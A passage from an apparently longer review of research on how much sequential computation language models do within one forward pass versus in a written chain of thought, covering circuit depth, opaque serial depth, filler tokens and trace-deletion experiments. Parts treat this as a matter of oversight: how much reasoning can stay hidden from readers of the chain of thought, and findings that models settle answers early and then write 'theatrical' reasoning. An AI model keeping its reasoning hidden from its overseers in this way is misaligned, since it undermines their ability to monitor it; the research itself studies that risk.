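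| New problems of the same type | Likely failure | Success only if the argument carries over | Success if the method is general | Success, less often as the steps increase |

The truncated-problem test can give a misleading result for a solution to an open problem. The statements of Erdős's problems have been public for decades, so a model may well complete them from memory. Completing a statement is not evidence that the model has seen a proof, since for some of these problems no proof existed.

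Paraphrased and newly derived proofs are the hardest to tell apart. An exact search finds only short matches for both, and the tester has no known original of either to use as a prompt. Retraining without the source could separate them in principle, but the tester would first have to find the source, and a mathematician could then compare the two arguments directly. New problems would be a better test, as they are for arithmetic. A short program can generate any number of new calculations of a chosen length, but it is much harder to produce new theorems that need the same method as an old one and are about as difficult.

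## How many sequential steps a language model can take

A model that must answer immediately has little time to calculate. If a newly generated problem needs more steps than the model can take, the model must have reached a correct immediate answer some way other than by calculating it. Such problems would be a stricter test than random arithmetic. But Bennett counted the steps of a machine that performs them one at a time, whereas the processors that run language models perform thousands of operations at once.

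### Total work and serial depth

The total work of a computation is the number of operations in it. Its serial depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each needs the result of the one before. Adding 32 numbers takes 31 additions, so one person needs 31 steps. Sixteen people can add the numbers in pairs, eight of them can then add the 16 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 5 rounds. Adding in pairs still takes 31 additions, but its serial depth is 5.

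Some enormous computations have little serial depth. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, point out that N computers can try every possible key to a cipher N times as fast as one. Most of the work of factoring can also be split this way, so Weis could spread the factoring of RSA-896 over many GPUs.

Rivest and colleagues wanted a calculation that nobody could speed up by using more computers, so that a sender could lock a message until a future date. Their puzzle consists of a number a, a count t, and a number n that is the product of two secret primes. The solver must find the remainder when a^(2^t) is divided by n. The direct method is to square a, take the remainder after division by n, and repeat with the result until there have been t squarings. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a second computer hardly helps.

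The sender can take a shortcut because they know the primes. If a shares no factor with n, only the remainder of the exponent after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) matters. For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, a = 2 and t = 10. Then (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4, and the answer is 2^4 = 16. The direct method reaches the same answer after ten squarings: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. With primes of realistic size, the shortcut needs a few thousand multiplications even if t is a trillion.

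When the primes are large and unknown, the fastest method Rivest and colleagues knew was to do the t squarings in order, because factoring n takes far longer. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind whose solution would open a time capsule. People have since solved it, as he recounts in a talk transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

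Logical depth does not distinguish the two kinds of computation. As far as anyone knows, a prime factor of n is deep relative to n, and the puzzle's answer is deep relative to a, n and t. Depth measures running time on one machine, so it doesn't indicate whether a million machines would finish sooner. The difference matters a great deal for language models because a forward pass does a lot of work in very few consecutive steps.

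### What one forward pass can compute

A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor per gate, a circuit runs in time proportional to its depth. The circuit depth of a function is the least depth of any circuit that computes it, usually with a limit on size.

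Two classes of shallow circuits matter for language models, and in both the depth stays constant as the input length n grows, while the size is at most polynomial in n. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, which can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ circuits can count and multiply, whereas AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s.

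A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input makes a forward pass wider but hardly deeper. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved two limits for transformers that answer at once:

- If every number inside the model has a fixed number of bits, the model can solve only problems in AC⁰.
- If the number of bits can grow with log n, and the model uses fixed-point numbers, it can solve only problems in TC⁰.

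They leave open whether the TC⁰ limit also holds for floating-point numbers whose precision grows with log n.

A very short chain of thought doesn't lift these limits. A chain of about log n tokens has only polynomially many possible values, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written.

A transformer can take more sequential steps if it generates a longer chain of tokens. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a chain of T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, for any T polynomial in the input length n. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. The model reads the values of that gate's two inputs from earlier tokens, combines them and writes the result. Later passes can use this result from the bottom layer up. The construction needs a different transformer for each input length, because the list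 of gates is built into the model. It proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, obtained similar results for a single transformer that handles every input length.

| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
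| About log n tokens | At most the problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
| About n tokens | At least every problem solvable by reading the input once with a fixed number of memory states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The precision in these results grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The proofs of what a chain makes possible also assume a slightly generalised normalisation step and an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which one position reads from others). In this form of attention, a position averages equally over the positions it selects and never reads from itself. The upper limits hold without these two assumptions.

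Whether a chain adds power at this precision depends on a conjecture. TC⁰ is part of NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n, and most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger. If the two were equal, a transformer could solve some problems without a chain that now seem to need one. At fixed precision, a chain provably adds power, because it lets the model determine whether the number of 1s in its input is even, which the model can't do without one.

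### Rearranging five cups

A standard test problem gives the model a list of rearrangements of five cups and asks for the final order. The obvious method is to apply them one at a time. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers to name a cup's final position, those that did not write out a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Adding the intermediate results as training labels did not make up for the missing chain of thought, so a lack of information in training does not explain the failure.

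Li and colleagues also tested repeated squaring modulo a prime below 1,000. Models without a chain of thought had difficulty learning it, but this is weaker evidence that the task needs many steps. When the modulus is a prime p, the exponent can be reduced modulo p − 1, so the shortcut of Rivest and colleagues works without factoring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly satisfy the conditions under which repeated squaring is thought to be hard.

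*Ceiling of a Task* measures how many rearrangements of five items small trained transformers can follow in one pass, using the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps. Models with 2 layers followed about 8, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. The models can follow more rearrangements than they have layers because rearrangements, like numbers being added, can be combined in pairs. Combining 64 of them takes 63 operations but only 6 rounds if the operations in each round happen in parallel. The serial depth of a task can therefore be much smaller than the number of steps in the obvious method.

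For this reason, researchers disagree about which tasks count as "inherently serial". Li and colleagues apply the term to the cup problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for problems that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve even if their depth grows as a fixed power of log n. This definition excludes the cup problem. The paper's examples include predicting Rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are inherently serial in this sense. If so, no general method can skip many rows of Rule 110, whereas a method for skipping rows does exist for the automaton in which each cell adds its right-hand neighbour.

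Liu and colleagues propose that progress on reasoning, planning and simulation requires specifically more serial computation. They cite results on four mathematics benchmarks in which one long reasoning chain outperformed a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. These results fit the hypothesis, but they could also have occurred because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the chains share. Liu and colleagues also note that a problem may be inherently serial in general even though most cases in practice are easy to solve in parallel or approximately.

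Retrieving a stored chain in a fixed number of passes is a shallow computation, so it cannot account for a model's success on a task that shallow circuits cannot do. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that when a shallow circuit imitates a model's chains, the average difference between the imitated and real chains, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least as large as the gap between the model's accuracy and the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach. On long random lists of the 60 rearrangements, a shallow circuit can do no better than guessing, under the usual conjectures, so if a model always answers correctly, the difference must be at least about 59/60.

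### Opaque serial depth

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't give a limit for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate such limits. They want to make AI systems easier to oversee. Any reasoning too long for one pass has to go through the chain of thought, which people can read.

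A neural network's depth can be defined using circuits in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. The network's depth is the least depth of any such circuit that computes the same function as the network and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights.

Some points in the computation count as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. **Opaque serial depth** is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next. For a model that writes one token at a time, it is the depth of a single forward pass at the maximum input length.

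Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero as its last step.

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights in parallel and applies the function, which gives a depth of 2.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (depth 1), adds the products in pairs (depth 2) and applies the function (depth 1), for a total of 4.
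3. The output multiplies four values by weights (depth 1) and adds the products (depth 2), for a total of 3.

The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although it performs 47 operations.

The same method gives these figures for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights are public:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Increase when the input length doubles |
|---|---|---|
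| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth grows slowly with input length because attention sums numbers from all positions, and summing twice as many numbers in pairs takes only one more round.

All four figures are upper bounds because each comes from one particular circuit, and a shallower one may exist. They count elementary operations, so a model cannot take 11,662 steps of reasoning in one pass. Multiplying and adding thousands of numbers takes more than a dozen units of depth, and a layer does this several times.

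A chain of thought multiplies the number of sequential steps a model can take. If Gemma 3 27B writes 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to about 11.7 million dependent operations in sequence, with a readable token at least every 11,662 operations.

### Why the circuit needs a size limit

Circuit depth is a poor measure of computation unless circuit size is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a lookup table can compute any function of n inputs, with one entry for each possible combination of input values. Its size is exponential in n, but its depth is only about n. Without a size limit, a system that reasoned through millions of hidden steps would count as shallow because a lookup table could, in principle, store all its answers.

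The size limit rules out such a table much as Bennett's limit on plausible programs rules out a print program that a far shorter description could generate. But Bennett's limit allows a program of any length if it is incompressible. The circuit limit applies only to size, wherever the contents came from, so a circuit may contain a table of a billion answers that a ten-line program could generate, provided the table fits. The model's weights are also included in the circuit without an added penalty, much as they are when depth is measured relative to the weights.

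Circuit depth also differs from logical depth in that it applies to a function of many inputs rather than a single string. For any one question, a trivial circuit can output the correct answer whatever the input. A single answer therefore has no serial depth of its own, so a test needs many questions, as with the random sums.

A limit on circuit size that is "polynomial in the number of weights" can constrain a family of growing networks, but it excludes nothing for a single network, because any circuit satisfies some polynomial. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead sets a fixed maximum of 10^26 gates. A table with one gate for each possible input would reach that maximum with inputs of 86 bits, or about five tokens. Almost all prompts are longer, so the maximum rules out a complete table for them, much as Shieber's calculations did for conversations.

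Even so, the limit may not exclude every misleading circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people who base decisions on the measure might consider only circuits that experts judge natural.

### What a correct immediate answer implies

If a task needs more serial steps than one pass allows, a correct immediate answer came from storage, a shortcut or luck. Storage means the weights contain the answer or a large part of the work. A shortcut is a shallower method than the one the tester had in mind.

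Repeated squaring is the clearest example. A tester multiplies two new large primes to get n, then asks for the last three digits of the result of squaring a number a million times modulo n. As far as anyone knows, this calculation has a serial depth of at least a million, compared with at most 11,662 for one pass of Gemma 3 27B. The tester can check the answer almost instantly because they know the primes. The weights cannot contain the answer because n was chosen after training, and a guess has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If a model answered ten such questions correctly, it would almost certainly have a shortcut, such as a fast way to factor n.

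The answer should be a single token, because a model that writes a longer answer gets another pass for each token. The test also depends on the unproven assumption that repeated squaring has no general shortcut. For most tasks, people know much less about the minimum number of serial steps. They usually know only how many steps a person takes, which can be far from the minimum, as in the cup problem.

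A model can get an immediate answer wrong even when the task is not too deep for it. *Ceiling of a Task* tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights on the problem of the 60 rearrangements, described as rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, none of the models scored above 3%, even on lists of four rotations, while guessing scores 1.7%. Four rotations are not too deep for models of that size, since trained models with two layers can follow eight. The Qwen3 models did equally badly on a version that shallow circuits can solve, so they apparently had not learned to do either task without writing out the steps.

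### Measured performance without a chain of thought

Greenblatt (2025) tested how well models do mathematics when they must answer immediately, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems this way. With each problem repeated five times in the prompt, the model solved 51%, including about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. When it was allowed to reason first, it solved 90.6%.

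On older public competition problems, the same model scored 80–90% without a chain of thought, regardless of difficulty. On the 907 problems, its success fell as difficulty rose, which suggests calculation, as a similar decline did with random arithmetic. The lack of a decline on the older problems suggests recall, so Greenblatt concludes that they had leaked. The difficulty ratings are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them itself, but that is unlikely to explain why such a strong relationship disappeared only on the older problems.

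Greenblatt also generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. Opus 4.5 got about 47% right when it answered immediately. It probably calculated those answers in the forward pass, because the weights cannot store answers to so many possible expressions and seven operations are far fewer than a large model's depth allows.

Another way to test the limit is to put filler tokens between the question and the answer. These are tokens with no useful content, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. They give the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but they don't add serial depth because information still passes through the same number of layers.

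*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not improve the scores of two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common benchmarks, although it could match a chain of thought on certain tasks. Newer models do benefit from filler. According to Greenblatt, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, and 300 words of meaningless Latin worked equally well. On the arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised its score from 47% to 59%.

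The gains have the limits one would expect from extra width. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that they grow with the amount of filler, then level off and eventually reverse. It also cites Greenblatt's finding that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, however, filler lowered the same model's score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

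There is direct evidence that models calculate at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* took the internal values that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had computed there for one question and transplanted them into a run on another. The models' answers changed to match the transplanted values. An output with no visible reasoning, only a row of dots, may therefore still be the result of a calculation.

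Some tasks that seem to need many sequential steps are now easy for a model to do in a single pass. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models and found that GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without filler and 100% of the time with it. People need many steps to multiply such numbers, but the 16 single-digit products don't depend on one another, so they can be computed in parallel and then added. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the result is consistent with the limits on shallow circuits.

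The highest figures so far are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts without a chain of thought. Its estimate for Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for mathematics alone is 30 minutes. The same forecasters' earlier median prediction was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

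Half an hour of human work does not correspond to any fixed number of serial steps, because people do one thing at a time even when parts of the task could be done in parallel. But Astra also improved sharply on tasks meant to require serial reasoning, such as following a series of lookups. It may have learned better shortcuts, or each pass may be deeper.

Some designs make a pass much deeper. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so its depth grows with the number of loops. A model that passes its internal state to the next step without turning it into a token could take 1,000 hidden steps and have 1,000 times the opaque depth. Redwood Research calculates that no open model with an ordinary chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000 by its own version of the measure. It considers the public evidence about Astra consistent with a deeper architecture,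 though the cause of the change is unclear. Without knowing Astra's depth, an outsider cannot tell which tasks are too long for it to calculate in one pass, so a correct immediate answer to a long problem is weaker evidence of retrieval for Astra than for Gemma 3.

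## Experiments that limit, delete or inspect reasoning steps

Researchers who don't know how much a model can compute in one pass can still experiment on the reasoning steps it writes. They can forbid the steps, delete some of them, or stop the model partway and ask for its answer. Some of these experiments give evidence of how much computation the model does, and others of how much it needs. These amounts can differ greatly, because a model may write thousands of tokens before an answer it could have given immediately. The computation a model needs also differs from logical depth, which depends on the fastest plausible program of any kind.

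### Effective logical depth

*Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Bennett's theory to chains of thought. It treats a limit of T written steps as a limit of cT steps of sequential computation, where c is an unknown constant. It defines the depth a question requires using Bennett's second attempt at a definition, with the question supplied as input and programs allowed to be up to δ bits longer than the shortest.

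Wang and colleagues predict that if 40% of the questions in a test require more than cT steps, a model limited to T written steps will get at least about 40% of them wrong. Accuracy should stay low while T is too small and rise sharply once T covers the required depth. The prediction assumes that the model applies a general procedure and has not stored a large share of the answers, since a model that looks answers up needs no steps.

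Nobody can compute the required depth, so Wang and colleagues also propose a score that uses deletions. Let ρₜ be the probability that a model answers correctly with its full trace (the written steps) but incorrectly when step t is missing. Then

effective logical depth = c × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T).

With c = 1, the score is the expected number of single-step deletions that turn a correct answer wrong. If a trace has three steps, and deleting each one alone makes the answer wrong in 50%, 20% and 10% of cases, the score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

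The score can miss necessary work. A trace that gives every intermediate result twice scores close to zero, because deleting either copy leaves the other. Recited text can also score high, since a model reciting a proof from memory may make errors when a line is missing.

### Running sums with and without steps

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to add up lists of 4, 8, 16 or 32 random integers between −9 and 9, with 500 lists of each length. The model either gave the total at once or wrote the running total after each number. In a third condition, they gave it the first two or four running totals from a trace with a correct answer, and it had to give the final total without writing more steps.

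The last column of the table gives the approximate success rate of always answering zero, the most likely total.

| Numbers to add | No steps | First 2 steps supplied | First 4 steps supplied | All steps written | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 45.8% | – | 100% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 85.8% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 1.3% |

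With 32 numbers and no steps, the model did no better than a program that always prints zero. Its scores with full traces understate how well it does arithmetic, because 27% of the traces at this length were incomplete or unreadable and counted as wrong. Of the remaining traces, 78.5% ended in the right total. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly and scored 49.8% on 32 numbers with all steps written.

These results fit the predicted low plateau followed by a rise. But accuracies for partial traces are reported only for two and four supplied steps, so they don't show where the rise occurs for sums of 32 numbers. The rise may be gradual near the end, because the model already succeeded 46% of the time with only two numbers left to add.

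Wang and colleagues tested whether the low scores for partial traces were just due to the ban on further steps. They supplied the first few steps of a 32-number sum and let the model continue freely. Accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 1.8% when it had to stop. They conclude that missing computation, not the ban, explains the plateau. That is hard to believe, because both main models solve about half or more of these sums when they write every step from the start. Being given a few correct steps should not make them fail almost every time, so something in the prompt or the scoring probably caused the failures.

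Another check used Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking mode that users can turn off. When two steps of a 32-number sum were visible, it scored 0% with thinking off and 68.7% with thinking on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the thinking version does more of the computation in its hidden states. But Qwen3's thinking mode writes a chain of thought in a separate section before the answer, so a simpler explanation is that the model may have written the missing steps there.

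In this experiment, the models needed to write out long sums. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, also compared answers with and without written steps, using public benchmarks and 800 questions from most of them. To prevent written reasoning, Kurtulush limited most answers to 32 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.8% without steps and 73.6% with them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. On MATH, steps raised its score from 4.7% to 63.3%. Steps made little difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects (68.8% without and 71.3% with), or on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (82.2% and 85.5%).

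A theorem about the limits of one forward pass motivated Kurtulush's study, but for these models it applies only to prompts of more than 10^(10^34) tokens, so the evidence is purely experimental. Within benchmarks, accuracy without reasoning steps fell as questions needed more dependent steps, while accuracy with reasoning steps hardly changed, which suggests that the models calculated the answers. The small effect of reasoning steps on MMLU and ARC is harder to interpret, because they add nothing whether the model can calculate the answer in one pass or remembers it. Kurtulush acknowledges that the models may have seen the ARC questions in training.

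Newer models also depend on written reasoning for some tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on tasks that are simple for people. Counting only tasks solved in all four attempts, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning tokens and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort produced 78% of this gain. Reasoning mainly made the models more reliable, and did less to increase the share of tasks they could solve at least once in four attempts.

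### Hiding part of a correct trace

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues took 150 correct traces of each length. They hid step t and all the steps after it, repeated the numbers still to be added, and asked the model to continue to the final total. They left out cases where the last visible total equaled the final one.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then gave a wrong total. "Early" means the hidden part began in the first 15% of the trace, and "late" means it began in the last 30%.

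| Numbers to add | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 13.4% | 23.1% |
| 16 | 34.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 32 | 53.2% | 21.1% | 12.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that early steps matter most in long computations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the failure rate after early truncation rose from 1.4% with 8 numbers to 73.7% with 32. But the experiment truncates traces rather than deleting single steps. A model that loses everything from step 2 onwards has 31 additions left to do, while one that loses only the last step has one. Early truncation should therefore cause more failures even if every step matters equally.

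Changing the prompt also causes failures. With 8 numbers, the early region contains only the first step, so the researchers hid the entire trace. The model then had the same list of numbers it had already added correctly, but it still failed 9.4% of the time. It used greedy decoding both times, so random sampling can't explain these failures.

Llama repeated the last visible total as its answer in about 20% of the early failures with 32 numbers and 32% of those with 16 numbers. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a model can resume a calculation under a particular prompt, not how much computation the original answer needed.

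### Deleting steps from written solutions

The third experiment used 1,000 GSM8K problems with human-written solutions in two styles, a plain one and a "Socratic" one that breaks the problem into smaller questions. In the *extract* condition, Llama 3.1 8B received only the solution and had to read off the answer. In the *repair* condition, it also received the problem and could solve the problem again. With the problem alone and no written steps, it scored 15.7%, close to Kurtulush's figure.

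Wang and colleagues then deleted the first one, two or three steps of solutions from which the model had previously given the right answer.

| Steps deleted from the start | Extract, plain | Extract, Socratic | Repair, plain | Repair, Socratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 76.5% | 79.8% |

The high extract scores are unsurprising, because the end of a solution usually contains the answer. The lower repair scores are odder, because the model had the same remaining steps and the problem too. It apparently tried to solve the problem again when it could have copied the answer from the last line. The two conditions differ mainly in which task the prompt led the model to attempt.

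This experiment also includes true single-step deletions, the kind that the definition of effective logical depth requires. For the plain solutions, they turned correct answers wrong at these rates:

| Deleted step | Extract | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 54.9% | 18.8% |

The five rates add up to an effective logical depth of about 1.6 for extracting and 1.0 for repairing. These totals are rough because short solutions have no fourth or fifth step and drop out. A measure of computation should give the opposite order, since reading a number off a page takes far less computation than solving the problem again. Later steps are more likely to identify the final answer. Wang and colleagues kept only cases in which the right number still appeared somewhere, but without the line that identified it as the answer,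 the model probably chose another number.

Deleting steps also changes a solution's format, so as a control the researchers masked the first two steps instead, which removed their content but preserved the solution's length and layout. In the repair condition, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 83.0% with masking and to 70.2% with deletion. Masking removed the same intermediate results as deletion but lowered accuracy by less than a third as much. This suggests that missing results were not the dominant cause of the drop under deletion, although Wang and colleagues say they were.

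The contrast between extracting and repairing also appeared on harder benchmarks, though its size varied. After the researchers deleted three steps from MATH solutions, Llama's repair score fell from 94.0% to 68.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 95.2% to 89.4%. On MathQA, another set of word problems, Llama's extract score also fell, from 88.4% to 80.5%.

### The link to Bennett's depth

The answers in these experiments are too short for their logical depth to be informative. The total of even the longest list fits in 10 bits. If δ is larger than 10 bits plus a small overhead, a program that just prints the total counts as near-shortest, and the required depth is close to zero for every list. A smaller δ makes the depth depend on the choice of universal machine. Bennett's definition therefore gives little support to the prediction of a plateau, which depends mainly on the assumption that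 the model does not store answers.

The theory assumes that the model did not look up its answer, so it cannot serve as a test for retrieval. The assumption is safe for the long lists, which are far too numerous to store. It is less safe for lists of four, because there are only 19^4 = 130,321 of them and the model could recall some of the correct immediate answers. It is doubtful for GSM8K, whose problems and solutions have been public for years.

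The low scores without steps don't establish a limit on computation either. The limits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for a single pass are well above what adding 32 numbers in pairs requires. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small models from 2024, have not learned to add them in a single pass. A stronger model might do so and show no plateau, even though the sums and their logical depth would be the same.

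Wang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They describe their prediction as an explanatory toy model and say that the deletion score depends on the prompt and can reflect formatting or surface cues. Effective logical depth measures which text a model relies on in a particular set-up. It can help check whether an explanation influenced an answer, but it does not estimate Bennett's depth.

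### When the answer is ready

Another method leaves the trace intact and measures how early the model could have stopped. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3 models after each sentence of reasoning and had them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the trace for only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by 2%.

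The average covers very different tasks. Answers almost never changed when the task was choosing a tool from a list, but about half changed at some point on multiple-choice questions. Where the answer never changes, the model did much more computation than it needed to choose it. The model may still have calculated the answer rather than retrieved it, because one forward pass can do a good deal of arithmetic.

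Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They used three ways to find the model's eventual answer partway through a trace:

- They interrupted the model and made it answer.
- They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal values.
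- They asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On MMLU questions, interrupting the model or using the probe often revealed the final answer near the start, long before the text did. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

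But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early answers were much less accurate, and all three methods improved gradually along the trace. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between how fast the probe and the text improved, where zero means that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

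Boppana and colleagues attribute the early answers on MMLU to recall. This is plausible because most MMLU questions ask for facts, but the probe cannot distinguish recall from calculating the answer in one pass. Late answers are also ambiguous, because a model may need to recite a memorised solution line by line before it reaches the result.

How much of a trace is necessary also depends on the model, even when the questions, and therefore their logical depth, are the same. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, whereas the full model's answers could often be decoded from the start.

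Some of the reasoning on easy questions was genuine. When asked what a line of Python code prints, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer for Python 2. The question specified Python 3, and when the reasoning text mentioned this at step 38, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Across MMLU, signs of doubt or sudden realisation appeared about twice as often in traces where the probe's confidence was not high throughout as in traces where it was.

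*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracks how a model's chance of ending with the correct answer changes along the reasoning trace. Models that answered wrongly had rarely settled on the wrong answer from the start. Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode drifted towards it gradually more often than it switched suddenly. The change in this chance at each step is a closer measure of the computation the model needs than the number of tokens.

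A trace can be useful without being a valid argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that training usually rewards a trace for leading to a correct answer, without requiring a valid derivation. A trace's token count measures how much computation the model did, but not how much of it the answer needed. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares short and long traces that the same model wrote for the same question with the same plan, and concludes that content matters, not length.

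### How late in the layers a prediction settles

Researchers have also looked for signs of computational effort within a single forward pass. They usually apply the model's final output step to the values in an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to identify "deep-thinking tokens".

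Let p be the model's final probabilities for the next token and q the probabilities at an earlier layer. The distance between them is

D = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. D is zero when p and q are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D is at most 0.5, and it counts as deep-thinking if this happens in the last 15% of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, these are layers 31 to 36.

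Words such as "and" tend to settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late. In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, the token "13" settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it. One would expect this if the model calculated the number once and then copied it, but a number recalled from the weights might also settle late the first time.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model versions on four mathematics and science benchmarks. On average, accuracy had a correlation of 0.687 with the share of deep-thinking tokens and −0.594 with response length. Each correlation was calculated from the averages of just five groups of responses, which makes it look stronger than a correlation across individual responses would. The correlation for deep-thinking tokens also depends on the distance formula. On one benchmark, it changed from 0.869 to −0.698 when the researchers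 used another standard formula.

A response with a higher share of deep-thinking tokens can still involve less computation. On one geometry problem, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a correct response of 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% (about 710) were deep-thinking, and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% (about 3,850) were. Setting the model to a higher level of reasoning raised its accuracy but lowered the share. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn against comparing the share across models or settings.

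Other measurements found no extra depth on harder problems. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining existing ones. In a Qwen2.5 model with 64 layers, this was layer 43 for everyday sentence completion, 46 for GSM8K and 43 for competition mathematics. In a version trained on long reasoning traces, the layers for the same three tasks were 42, 42 and 46. They conclude that such training improves reasoning through longer sequences rather than deeper computation per token.

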